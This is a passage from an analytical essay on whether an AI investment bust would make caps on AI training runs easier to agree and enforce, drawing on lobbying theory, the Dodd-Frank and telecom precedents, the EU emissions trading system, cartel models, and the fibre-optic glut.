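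A coalition like Ellen's therefore already exists, and it formed without a crash. Mother Jones traces it to Black-led groups in Memphis that fought pollution from a site owned by Musk's company xAI. In Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*, the president of a farming organisation recounts how she and her neighbours in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, collected signatures for a limit on large data centres, which more than 76% of voters supported.

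These people mostly object to electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. A bust that stopped construction would give them much of what they want, and many might then stop campaigning. Some would stay angry. Sarah West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, told Hendrix that many data-centre deals leave local utilities and taxpayers with the costs if the project fails. But it would be hard to build a campaign to limit training runs on anger about an abandoned building site.

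It is also unclear how much voters care about AI. Mother Jones reports a poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Just before the election, HR NEWS said polls did not yet place AI high among voters' concerns. People asked directly about an issue tend to say it matters, so the lower estimate is probably closer to the truth. Politicians have more reason to worry about a Pew survey, reported in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), in which 58% of adults said they disliked politicians who supported building data centres near them.

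So far the votes have had little effect on the amount of computing power. More than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expects to add 38 gigawatts by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Local opposition can also stop projects without a formal ban. The tracker Data Center Watch found that opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025, as Mother Jones reported in *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). But developers can often build elsewhere.

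The industry also needs much less influence to block a measure than to pass one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A formal treaty needs two-thirds of the senators who vote, so 34 opponents are always enough to stop it. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future has said it will spend again in 2028.

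### Why a shrinking industry may lobby harder

Ellen assumes that a poorer industry will have less influence, but a respectable economic theory predicts nearly the opposite. *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* (Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud, 2007) examines why governments so often protect declining industries. Farming, textiles, steel and shipbuilding are among the most protected industries in the United States and Europe, even though growing industries usually have more money to offer politicians.

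Their answer depends on who keeps the gains from lobbying. Suppose ten companies rent out computing power, and each had to spend $100 million to get started. This is a sunk cost, which a company can't recover by leaving the business. In a boom, new companies keep entering until each one is worth exactly the $100 million it costs to create.

The ten companies now spend $2 million each on lobbyists, who obtain a subsidy that raises the industry's total value by a fifth, to $1.2 billion. Each company is briefly worth $120 million. But anyone can create such a company for $100 million, so two more enter, and twelve companies share the $1.2 billion. Each is then worth $100 million again, and the original ten have gained nothing from the $2 million each spent on lobbying.

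Then demand halves, and each of the ten companies is worth $50 million. The same subsidy raises that value to $60 million. Nobody will spend $100 million to create a company worth $60 million, so no new companies enter and the ten keep the whole gain from the subsidy.

| Per company, in $ million | Boom | Bust |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the subsidy | 100 | 50 |
| Value with the subsidy, before anyone enters | 120 | 60 |
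| Cost of entering | 100 | 100 |
| Value after any newcomers arrive | 100 | 60 |
| Gain after paying $2 million for lobbyists | −2 | +8 |

Lobbying for the subsidy pays only in the bust, even though the subsidy is worth half as much then. The subsidy can only be so large, because one big enough to push these companies above $100 million would attract newcomers again.

In Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's full model, demand in each industry switches randomly between high and low, and the government weighs political contributions against the public's welfare. The model has a second stable outcome, in which growing industries lobby too. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud think companies would avoid it, because the extra competitors who arrive in good times leave everyone poorer in bad times. If newcomers can enjoy the subsidy even briefly without helping to pay for the lobbying, established companies have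 even less reason to lobby in a boom.

The model doesn't fit frontier AI well, because very few companies can afford to enter. When newcomers can't enter, it predicts that growing industries will lobby too, which may be why AI companies spent so much on politics at the height of the boom. That would leave them less room to increase their lobbying in a bust. The model fits neoclouds better, since for several years almost anyone who could borrow enough could start one. It suggests that much of the extra lobbying after a bust would come from neoclouds and data-centre owners. The fit is still imperfect, because a neocloud can sell its chips, so not all of its investment is sunk.

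National Law Review expects the new local limits to shield existing data centres from competition, which could raise their rents. By Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's reasoning, their owners now have gains worth lobbying for in good times too.

Some evidence beyond the list of protected industries supports the theory. In early work on American data, Baldwin, Robert-Nicoud and a colleague found that a fall in demand did not predict more lobbying by itself, but in some versions of their test it did when companies also had a lot of sunk capital, as the theory predicts. Adelino and Dinc (2014), in *Corporate distress and lobbying*, measured the health of nonfinancial companies during the 2008 crisis by the price of insuring their debt. The weaker companies lobbied more in early 2009, when the government was preparing a stimulus package. By the same measure, the companies to watch for more lobbying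 in December 2026 would be CoreWeave, SoftBank and Oracle.

All of this concerns companies seeking government help, which is different from resisting limits. A desperate company might accept a limit in exchange for a rescue, or even welcome the limit. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud warn that production quotas make lobbying more profitable because they keep competitors out, and a cap on training could do the same for companies that had already trained the best models. The industry's influence might then help a limit pass, but the limit would probably be lenient.

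### What banks and telephone companies did after their own busts

The banks are hard to reconcile with Ellen's argument, because they kept lobbying after they helped cause a crash and the public blamed them for it. Finance, insurance and property companies spent $420 million on federal lobbying in 2007 and $459 million in 2008, according to Sunlight Foundation's *They Frankly Own The Place* (2009). Americans for Financial Reform put the 2009 total at about $465 million in *Opposition to Financial Regulatory Reform Activities in 2009* (2009). The eight largest banks increased their spending by 12% that year, and financial companies employed at least 70 former members of Congress.

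The crash clearly didn't stop the banks from lobbying, but it is much less certain that it made them lobby harder. The industry's lobbying grew by 9% in 2008 and by less than 2% in 2009. Congress was also rewriting banking law, which would have led to lobbying whether or not the banks were losing money.

The banks' money didn't save them from regulation, either. In 2010, when lobbying by investment firms reached a record $101 million, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which CNNMoney (2012) describes as an unprecedented change to the way Wall Street does business. So Ellen is right that an industry in disgrace can lose a vote it would normally have won. The banks had become unpopular, though not poor or distracted, and members of Congress had more to fear from voters than from donors.

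The banks had more success in shaping the details of the Dodd-Frank bill. The 34 House members who proposed amendments to weaken consumer protection had received $3.8 million from the financial sector in 2009, according to Christian Science Monitor's *Wall Street’s fingerprints evident on financial reform bill*. Goldman Sachs hired a former aide to Barney Frank, the bill's sponsor in the House, and increased its annual lobbying spending from $3.4 million in 2008 to $4.6 million by 2010 (Sunlight Foundation, *Lobbyists swarm agencies as Dodd-Frank is implemented*, 2011). After the bill became law, the lobbyists turned to the agencies that had to write the rules. They slowed those rules down, according to Truthout's *Commercial Banks Spent Record $62 Million on Lobbying in 2011* (2012).

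An international limit on AI would be especially vulnerable to this kind of work. Officials must decide how many operations to allow, whether several smaller training runs add up to one large one, and who may inspect a data centre. Newspapers have usually lost interest by the time these questions are settled. Legislators could vote for a limit in the first months after a bust, while the public is angry, and end up with one that restricts nobody.

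But some of the banks that lobbied against reform had just received billions of dollars of public money, an advantage that AI companies might lack. An AI company that the government allowed to fail would have no lobbyists.

The telecoms bust after 2000 is a better guide to that possibility, though the evidence is what companies obtained, not how much they spent. WorldCom, which had borrowed heavily during the boom and falsified its accounts, went bankrupt in 2002 and lost whatever influence it had in Washington. The regional telephone companies, which still collected a monthly bill from most American households, kept their influence. In 2003 they persuaded the Federal Communications Commission to exempt much of their new fibre from rules that made them share lines with competitors. Within three years, one of them had bought AT&T and another had bought what remained of WorldCom.

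### Who would be left to lobby

An AI bust could sort companies in a similar way. Independent developers and neoclouds would be in WorldCom's position, while Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft would be in the telephone companies' position. The survivors would be fewer and larger, and they already employ lobbyists on tax, competition law and many other issues. Three companies can also agree on a position and share the cost of lobbying more easily than thirty can. West worries about this outcome even without a bust, because a handful of companies were growing steadily closer to the government when she spoke to Hendrix in November 2025.

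The few very large companies left after a bust may have less political influence than their size suggests, for two reasons. First, limits on AI would threaten them less. A halt treaty could destroy a company that sells only frontier models, but Alphabet would still have its advertising business, so it might save its political favours for issues it cared about more. Second, a few very large companies make an obvious political target. Democrats won the House in November, and Miller and colleagues reported that Senator Ed Markey was already promising tech executives a large number of subpoenas.

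A bust would also weaken the influence of AI companies' employees, who have restrained the industry from within. OpenAI employees got Brockman to withdraw his $25 million, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the statement on pacing in July. They could speak up because their employers badly needed them and several rivals would have quickly hired them. After layoffs, with fewer companies to move to, far fewer employees would risk speaking up.

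## Whether limits would be cheaper to accept and to keep after a bust

After a bust, AI companies would probably still have enough influence to fight a limit that would set them back a lot, but they would have less reason to fight one that would set them back only a little. A developer's loss from a limit is the value of the development it prevents, so it depends on what the developer would have done without the limit. For example, a ban on training bigger models would cause no loss if no company could afford to train one anyway.

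A limit that is easy to accept during a bust can become hard to keep once investment returns. Suppose two countries agree during a slump never to train a model above a certain size, and neither has the money to try. Both give up almost nothing by signing. Five years later investors have returned, and one country's generals want a larger model that could break into the other's computer networks. That country now has the money and a strong motive to break the agreement.

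A bust would also reduce only some of the drawbacks of limits. Scher and colleagues list several for their halt treaty: people would go without useful AI, industry and financial markets would lose money, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and authoritarian governments might abuse the system. After a bust, investors would already have taken many of the losses that a treaty would otherwise cause. But inspections would be just as likely to leak secrets, and an American president might care even more about the country's lead if Chinese developers had come through the bust in better shape than American ones.

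### When a cap would begin to bind

Suppose states agree that nobody may use more than 20 times the computing power of today's largest training run. If the largest run grows by a factor of *g* every year, it reaches a cap of *m* times today's level after this long:

years until the cap binds = ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

With fivefold annual growth, the cap binds after ln(20) / ln(5) = 3.00 / 1.61, or about 1.9 years. If a bust slows growth to a doubling each year, it binds after 3.00 / 0.69, or about 4.3 years. These growth rates and the caps in the table below are illustrative.

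The last column shows a bust that ends after three years. During the bust the largest run doubles each year, reaching eight times the size of today's, and afterward it grows fivefold a year again. When the bust ends, the cap of 20 times today's largest run is only 2.5 times the largest run at that point, and developers reach it in another 0.6 years.

| Cap, as a multiple of today's largest run | Fivefold growth | Doubling each year | Doubling for three years, then fivefold growth |
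|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 years | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 20 | 1.9 years | 4.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 6.6 years | 4.6 years |

An American president who signed the 20-fold cap in the first weeks of a long bust could finish a four-year term before the cap restricted anyone. In a boom, the same cap would start to bind in less than two years. So a bust would make a high cap much easier to sign, but mainly because the cap would do so little. If the bust ended after three years, the cap would start to bind about seven months into the recovery, when the companies had money for lobbyists again.

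A government that planned further ahead would gain less from a delay before the cap became binding. If it discounted future losses by 10% a year and expected to lose the same amount each year once the cap was binding, a further delay of two and a half years would reduce the present value of its losses by only about a fifth.

The reason for the bust also affects how long the cap would be easy to keep. If models had stopped improving, larger training runs would be worth less even after investors came back, so the cap would stay easy to keep. If lenders had pulled out while models were still improving, larger runs would be as valuable as before but unaffordable, and the cap would be easy to keep only until somebody found the money.

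States could avoid some of this by limiting growth and leaving the final size open. They might forbid any training run more than twice as large as the previous year's largest. The rule would constrain no one while the largest runs were only doubling each year, but it would take effect as soon as growth sped up. It would suit a bust better than a fixed ceiling far above current practice. But any government expecting a recovery would see what it was giving up, so the rule would be easy to accept mainly for governments that had lost confidence in AI.

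A halt treaty is different because it would cap training compute below what developers already use. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times their limit. A developer working at that scale would have to shrink its training runs by 80% for the limit not to constrain it. Even a severe bust might not shrink runs that much, because companies have already paid for so many chips.

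Developers would still give up less under the halt treaty in a bust than in a boom. Scher and colleagues' proposal would let people keep using existing models, and a developer short of money would already be inclined to sell access to those and postpone training new ones. But the developer would lose the chance to resume training when funding returned, which might account for most of its remaining value to shareholders.

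### The European cap on emissions after 2008

The European Union's cap on carbon dioxide emissions has been through a bust. Under the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS), power stations, factories and other covered businesses must hold an allowance for each tonne they emit. The EU sets the cap by limiting the number of allowances, which companies can trade or save for later years. The price of an allowance is a good guide to how much the cap restrains them. At €25, a company saves money by avoiding a tonne of emissions if doing so costs less than €25. When companies have more allowances than they need, the price falls, and only the prospect of a later shortage keeps it above zero.

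After the crash of 2008, factories produced less and so emitted less, but the planned supply of allowances did not fall. The price dropped from nearly €25 in 2008 to around €7 in 2012, according to CIEP (2016), a Dutch energy research programme. By the start of 2013 there were about 2 billion surplus allowances, roughly enough for a year's emissions. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2014) attributed the surplus mainly to the economic crisis and a large inflow of international credits, which companies could use in place of allowances. The Commission expected the surplus to exceed 2.6 billion by 2020 and still to be about 2.1 billion in 2028.

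The campaign group Carbon Market Watch writes that the EU's emissions trading system "broke down" after 2009, with the price of allowances falling as low as €3. EUobserver's *Is there a fatal flaw in EU's emissions trading scheme?* describes a decade of low prices in which companies did little to cut emissions. On this evidence, the cap had almost no effect for years. The recession lowered emissions, and companies could save their unused allowances and emit more later.

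But the EU then tightened the system it already had:

- It held back 900 million allowances that it had planned to auction between 2014 and 2016, and later moved them into a reserve, according to Energimyndigheten's *The market stability reserve*, a page from the Swedish Energy Agency.
- On 6 October 2015 it created that reserve, with European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2015/1814* (2015).
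- From 2023 it cancelled allowances for good, more than 3 billion of them by September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026).

The EU's market stability reserve adjusts the supply of allowances by a formula. Each year the Commission counts the unused allowances. If there are too many, it auctions fewer over the following year and puts the difference in the reserve. If there are too few, it releases some from the reserve. The European Commission's *ETS Market Stability Reserve to reduce auction volume* (2021) gives the May 2021 count as 1,578,772,426. The formula at the time set the cut at 24% of the count, so the Commission withheld about 379 million allowances from the next year's auctions. Officials did not need a new vote to do this. A set of Commission slides presents this as the point of the design, with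 "No room for discretion based on political considerations".

The pandemic allows a rough comparison with 2008 because it brought a second slump, this time with the reserve operating. The surplus grew by 193 million allowances between the counts of May 2020 and May 2021, and the reserve's formula removed nearly twice that many from the auctions that followed. The *Review of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* concludes that the reserve helped the market withstand the shock. The two slumps differed in length and cause, so the market's resilience cannot be attributed to the reserve alone.

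By 2025 the surplus had fallen to 1.023 billion allowances, about half its size in 2013, according to Budín (2026), *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*. Sandbag (2026), a climate think tank, also counts allowances held in various reserves and still finds a surplus of 1.7 times a year's emissions. Despite the remaining surplus, the allowance price recovered. Importers of goods such as steel must buy certificates whose price follows that of EU allowances, and a certificate for the third quarter of 2026 cost €82.32, according to Kefeli (2026), *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*, published by the trade site SteelOrbis.

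### Whether a loose cap on AI could be tightened in the same way

The European case gives some support to signing a weak limit during a bust. When the EU decided to act, it already had a legal cap, a way to count emissions and companies that were used to reporting them. Building all of that from nothing in 2015 would have taken much longer. A loose cap on AI training could likewise give inspectors several years to locate chips and learn to monitor them while developers had little to hide.

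A limit on the size of each AI training run should work better than Europe's emissions cap in one respect, because developers could not save what they don't use. European companies saved their unused allowances, so a few years of low demand weakened the cap for a decade. A developer that trains nothing this year would still have to keep within the limit next year.

The EU could also tighten its cap more easily than the parties to an AI treaty could tighten theirs. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, could do so under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, in which a large majority of governments can outvote the rest. The United States and China would not accept being outvoted. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let the parties change its thresholds after it took effect, and would require only a few parties to consent so that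 changes could be quick. But either the United States or China could presumably refuse.

The EU also took seven years after the crash to create the reserve, and another eight to start cancelling allowances. The delay did limited harm, because each tonne of carbon dioxide adds only slightly to warming. People who want a halt treaty fear that a single training run could produce a system nobody can control. A cap that stays too high for seven years may not protect against that at all.

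The EU moved to loosen its carbon market once allowances became expensive. The market's reserve can currently keep 400 million allowances, and the EU cancels any above that number. In 2026 the Commission proposed suspending cancellation indefinitely. The member states preferred to suspend it until the end of 2030 and then double the threshold to 800 million. On 20 October negotiators for the member states and Parliament agreed to keep cancellation but raise the threshold to 700 million, Kefeli reports, so the reserve could later release up to 300 million more allowances. Parliament had not yet voted on letting the reserve keep more allowances when Curierul Național's *Rezerva pentru stabilitatea pieței* (2026) appeared on 23 November. Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) presents the wider reform as a threat to the EU's 2040 climate target.

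The 2026 compromise is modest and leaves the cap far tighter than it was in 2012. Still, it suggests that political support for a limit is tested when the limit becomes burdensome. Full compliance with an AI treaty during a bust would not show whether the treaty would hold once that happened.

### When an agreement is worth keeping

Two rival states have no court that could force them to obey a treaty. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off. They developed the theory mostly for companies that secretly agree on prices, which cannot sue each other either. Each company weighs the profit it could make by cheating now against the profits it would lose later, when the others found out and retaliated. The agreement holds if:

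gain from cheating now ≤ *d* / (1 − *d*) × (yearly profit with the agreement − yearly profit without it)

Here *d* is the value today of a dollar that arrives next year. Suppose two companies rent out chips and agree to charge a high price. If one charges slightly less, it takes the other's customers and earns an extra year's profit. A price war then ends both companies' profits for good. If *d* is 0.6, a dollar next year is worth 60 cents today, a dollar the year after is worth 36 cents, and so on. A dollar every year from next year on is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.6), or $1.50, so the company loses $1.50 for each dollar of yearly profit it gives up.

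The table applies the formula in four situations. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Gain from cheating now | Expected yearly profit if both keep the agreement | Value of that profit today | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom, with average years ahead | 30 | 16 | 24 | No |
| Slump, with average years ahead | 10 | 16 | 24 | Yes |
| Boom, with more growth ahead | 30 | 40 | 60 | Yes |
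| Slump, with further decline ahead | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | No |

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) studies the case in the top two rows. In its model, demand changes at random from one period to the next, so a good year doesn't help predict the following one. The loss from a future price war is therefore the same every year, but cheating gains a firm the most in a boom, when there are the most customers to steal, so firms are most tempted to cheat then.

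The companies respond by making the agreement less ambitious, giving up some profit in the boom to preserve it. Suppose the boom in the example comes in three years out of ten. If the companies lower the price in those years until each earns about $19 million, a company would gain only about $19 million by cheating, which is also what it would lose from a price war.

An earlier version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), compares this prediction with data on three American industries:

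- A railway cartel between Chicago and New York had its worst price wars in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three busiest years for rail shipments of grain between 1880 and 1886.
- Carmakers appear to have competed hard in 1955, when output rose by 45%, and to have colluded in the slower years on either side.
- The price of cement, relative to other prices, tended to rise in recessions and fall in booms.

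This evidence is suggestive, and Rotemberg and Saloner acknowledge that one could build models in which recessions cause price wars, as other economists soon did.

### Why a slump can also break an agreement

*The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, a 1991 paper by Haltiwanger and Harrington, changed the assumption about future demand. Companies in its model know that booms and slumps last for a while, so they expect falling demand this year to mean weaker demand next year. The gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but in a slump the companies have little future profit to protect, as in the last row of the table. Haltiwanger and Harrington found that the second effect is stronger, so the companies find it hardest to keep colluding in recessions.

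The two results are less opposed than they look. Fabra (2003) points out in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* that companies in Rotemberg and Saloner's model expect worse years to follow an unusually good one. Both models therefore predict that an agreement is harder to keep when companies can gain a lot by breaking it today compared with what it will be worth to them tomorrow. The risk comes from expecting demand to fall further, not from low demand itself.

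Staiger and Wolak (1992), in *Collusive Pricing with Capacity Constraints in the Presence of Demand Uncertainty*, modelled price agreements between companies that can each produce only a limited amount. They found that low demand breaks these agreements because it leaves companies with spare capacity. In a boom, for example, a chip-rental company has already rented out nearly all its chips, so it has few left for any customers it attracts by cutting its price. In a slump, it has spare chips and can take on its rival's customers at once. When companies have a little spare capacity, they all lower their prices together and keep their market shares, but when they have a lot, they undercut one another and their shares fluctuate.

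But spare capacity also helps companies punish a cheat. If the others have room to serve more customers, they can leave the cheat with almost none in a price war. If every company is working at full capacity, the others can't take on many more customers, so some still have to buy from the cheat. Fabra combined this effect with regular cycles of boom and recession. She found that agreements are most fragile in booms if capacity is tight, and in recessions if it is plentiful. In her simulations, companies needed the least patience to keep an agreement at an intermediate level of capacity, where they had enough to punish each other but not so much that cheating was very profitable.

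An AI bust would probably leave a lot of idle capacity, at least at first. By this reasoning, the idle capacity would make an agreement more fragile, although the next section covers how useful those chips would be.

### What the models suggest about states

All of these models describe companies fixing prices, so applying them to states that agree to limit AI is an inference. Economists have at least applied similar reasoning to governments setting tariffs. *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements* (Bown and Crowley, 2013) explains that two large countries keep tariffs low because each knows the other would respond to a breach with permanently high tariffs.

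In Bagwell and Staiger's *A Theory of Managed Trade* (1988), countries are most tempted to raise tariffs when trade surges, much as Rotemberg and Saloner's companies are most tempted to undercut each other in a boom. Countries preserve the agreement by allowing some extra protection during the surge. In Bagwell and Staiger's *Protection and the Business Cycle* (1995), booms and recessions last, and low tariffs become easier to maintain in a boom because trade is growing fast. The models of governments therefore differ on whether booms make cooperation harder or easier, as the models of companies do.

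The historical record is less worrying than the second of these models. Rose (2012), in *Protectionism Isn't Counter-Cyclic (anymore)*, examined more than 60 countries over 30 years, using 18 measures of protectionism, and found no general tendency for trade barriers to rise in downturns. Even in 2009, when world trade collapsed, the number of formal trade disputes did not jump. Before the Second World War, however, American tariffs were 4.69 percentage points higher in recessions than in expansions, according to a study Rose cites. States can evidently keep an agreement through a severe slump, and since 1945 they mostly have. But many countries already valued these agreements, and customs duties are much easier to observe than training runs.

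The gains and losses for AI limits differ from those in the chip-rental example. A state that breaks a limit gains a more capable AI system than its rival has, but it loses the rival's restraint and then has to pay for a race and live with the danger. A bust would reduce the gain, because fewer developers could afford a large secret training run. It could also reduce the loss. If both governments concluded that AI had been overrated, neither would value the other's restraint much, and both might let the inspections lapse to save money. Governments that still feared the technology would have more reason to maintain them. The models therefore give no general answer, but they suggest that an agreement signed out of fear of AI would last longer than one signed because AI no longer seemed to matter.

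A cap that nobody can afford to exceed is easy to keep, because there is nothing to gain by cheating. The temptation to cheat would return when funding recovered. But if the two governments then expected AI to keep growing in importance, they would also have more to lose from a race, so a recovery need not destroy the agreement. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, companies keep their agreement through booms by making it less demanding. A pacing agreement that allowed somewhat larger training runs in good times might outlast a fixed ceiling for the same reason, though anyone who thinks larger runs are dangerous would see that as a serious drawback.

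The models also depend on everyone seeing the cheating by the next period and still being able to punish it. A secret training run might go unnoticed for years, which would multiply the gain from cheating. And a government that expected one run to give it a permanent lead would have little reason to fear retaliation, in a boom or a bust.

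## Whether idle capacity and debt would push developers to keep scaling

Idle chips would do little to undermine an agreement if nobody could find a use for them. The nearest precedent is the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more cable across the United States and under the oceans than their customers needed. Most of the long-distance companies went bankrupt within a few years, and others bought the cable very cheaply.

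### The forecast behind the fibre overbuild

A group of new companies spent $50 billion or more in a few years on fibre-optic cables to carry data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Telecom's Fiber Pipe Dream* (2002). They expected demand to surge because executives, journalists and officials kept repeating that internet traffic doubled every three months or so.

Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* traced the claim to UUNet, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom. UUNet's chief scientist gave the figure in 1997. The US Commerce Department repeated it in 1998 with WorldCom as its only source, and UUNet was still using it in September 2000. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that it routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic.

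Traffic really had grown that fast in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought the public online, but then growth fell back to roughly a doubling each year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, in *Internet growth myths*, worked out what the popular figure would have meant. American networks carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Doubling every three months until the end of 2000 makes 24 doublings:

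15 × 2^24 ≈ 250 million terabytes a month

That total works out to about 1.6 terabytes for each of 150 million American users, or data streaming to every one of them day and night. Odlyzko estimated the real traffic at 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month, so the total implied by the popular growth rate was at least 7,000 times too high.

A company could also fail despite forecasting demand correctly. Global Crossing, which laid a cable from the United States to Europe, correctly assumed that demand would double each year. Odlyzko learned this when lawyers consulted him after the crash, as he describes in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (2023). But the company also assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits, and rivals who believed in much faster growth obtained all three. A data-centre owner could likewise forecast the demand for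 AI correctly and still fail because everyone else had built too much.

Engineers added to the glut by learning to send several colours of light down one strand of fibre. By 2002 a single strand with the best equipment could carry more than one and a half times as much as the whole world's network in 1994. Companies had buried spare strands for future growth, and better equipment kept delaying the need for them.

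### How little of the fibre anyone used

By the end of the boom there were 39 million miles of fibre, according to PBS. Dreazen cites an estimate from the research firm TeleGeography that only 2.7% of the installed fibre in the United States was in use in 2002. Laser Focus World reports another TeleGeography estimate, that 10% of the fibres carried traffic and that carriers had lit (installed equipment to send light through) only 10% of the channels in those. By that estimate, carriers were using about 1% of the fibre's capacity.

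*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (Hogendorn, 2004) suggests that there were fewer separate networks than there seemed to be. Carriers swapped and leased routes, so the same miles could appear in several companies' networks. But shared routes don't explain why so many fiber strands were unused.

If traffic doubled every year and each strand carried the same load, filling the unlit strands would have taken ln(1 / 0.027) / ln(2), or 5.2 years. At the 40% growth that Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who worked for WorldCom, expected for 2003, it would have taken nearly eleven years. Both figures are too low if carriers kept putting more data on the strands they had already lit.

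Prices collapsed in the meantime. In 1997 a bank that wanted a fast connection between New York and London paid about $14 million upfront and at least $250,000 a year. By 2002 it could have the same connection for $350,000 upfront and $15,000 a year. Across the industry, prices fell by an average of 65% a year for two consecutive years, to about an eighth of where they had started.

### Who bought the networks

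More than 60 telecom companies had gone bankrupt by 2002, according to *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January of that year, and WorldCom filed in July. When Dreazen was writing, the known irregularities in WorldCom's accounts exceeded $7.4 billion.

Bankruptcies made things worse for the companies that had avoided them. A carrier that shed its debts in bankruptcy court could stay in business and charge less than a rival that was still paying interest. The Los Angeles Times reported that Level 3, one of the survivors, owed more than $9 billion while competitors such as Williams were about to leave bankruptcy owing almost nothing. Analysts feared another round of price wars.

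Foreign companies bought some of the largest networks. In November 2004 the American conglomerate Tyco agreed to sell its undersea network, some 60,000 km of cable, to VSNL, India's leading telephone and internet company, for $130 million (Tyco 2004). That was about 4% of the network's peak value, since the market had valued it at more than $3 billion during the boom, according to CRN's *India's Tata Group Acquires Tyco Network At Bargain Price*. The losing bidder, India's Reliance, had already bought the cable operator FLAG Telecom that January for $211 million, as Business Standard's *VSNL acquires Tyco for $130 million* reported.

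The sale of Global Crossing took much longer because the US government worried about who would control its cables. Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong and ST Telemedia, owned by an arm of the Singapore government, had agreed to pay $250 million for a majority of the company. American security officials objected to Hutchison's ties to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hutchison May Drop Its Deal for Global*. The law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering (2003) recounted that Hutchison was finally persuaded to withdraw when the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers for national security risks, opened a formal investigation.

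ST Telemedia went ahead alone. The Pentagon still planned to oppose the purchase in July 2003, an official told Reuters in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times (2003). ST Telemedia won approval by promising to give American investigators access to the network and accept security-cleared US citizens on the board, according to InternetNews' *FCC Approves Global Crossing Deal*. It made these promises in a formal agreement with the FBI, the Justice Department, the Pentagon and Homeland Security. The telecoms regulator consented in October, 21 months after the bankruptcy filing, though one of its commissioners still pointed out that a foreign government would control the buyer (Copps, 2003, *Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*).

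ST Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of the company, a price that valued all the shares at about $407 million. The network had cost nearly $4 billion to build, according to Light Reading.

### Why cheap assets stay in use

A bust bankrupts the owners of an asset but usually leaves the asset intact. Suppose a neocloud borrows to buy chips and has to earn $1.50 per chip-hour to repay the loan. It also spends 50 cents per chip-hour on electricity, cooling, staff and the building. All prices in this example are invented.

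| Dollars per chip-hour | Original owner | Buyer who pays a fifth of the original price |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of buying the chip | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| Cost of running it | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | 2.00 | 0.80 |

If a glut pushes the rent down to $1.20 an hour, the original owner can't repay its lenders, but it keeps the chips running because they still earn 70 cents an hour more than they cost to run. When it eventually goes bankrupt, whoever buys the chips makes a profit of 40 cents an hour at the same rent. Nobody has a reason to switch the chips off until the rent falls below the running cost of 50 cents.

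Fibre costs much less to run, yet the new owners evidently left some of it unused. Odlyzko's impression, from talking to people in the industry, is that carriers never used much of the fibre from around 2000 because better fibre came on the market, though he asked for firmer data. Carriers did use some of the empty conduits, the pipes that protect the cable. They had commonly buried four and put fibre in only one, so years later they could push newer fibre through the others.

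### How chips differ from fibre

Chips go out of date faster than fibre. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University says AI chips usually lose their economic value within a few years, and heavy use also wears them out. The fibre that newcomers bought cheaply after the dot-com crash lasted for decades.

In the example above, suppose a new generation of chips does four times the work and costs $3.00 an hour, including the purchase. A new chip does an hour of the old chip's work for 75 cents, so the old chip, which costs only 50 cents an hour to run, can still compete. If the next generation lowers the 75 cents to 45, the old chip is not worth running, even for someone who got it free. Electricity therefore limits how long a bankrupt company's chips can depress the market. The limit comes sooner where power is scarce,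 because an old chip uses power that a better one could use.

Accountants disagree about how long chips last. A company that buys $30 billion of them reports a cost of $5 billion a year if it expects them to last six years, and $10 billion if it expects three. Ramzanali notes that companies have changed the lifespans they assume in ways that don't match trends in the technology. If the longer estimates are too optimistic, lenders have less valuable collateral than they think, and a bust would leave less useful equipment behind.

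A data centre's building, with its cooling and large electricity connection, can house several generations of chips. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School, quoted in the Bulletin, thinks that if many data centres closed, most of the local power equipment would be unnecessary, though long-distance lines would remain useful. Whether a bust would slow AI permanently depends more on the grid connections than on the chips, because developers in a later boom could fill the same halls with new chips in far less time than it takes to find a site and get power.

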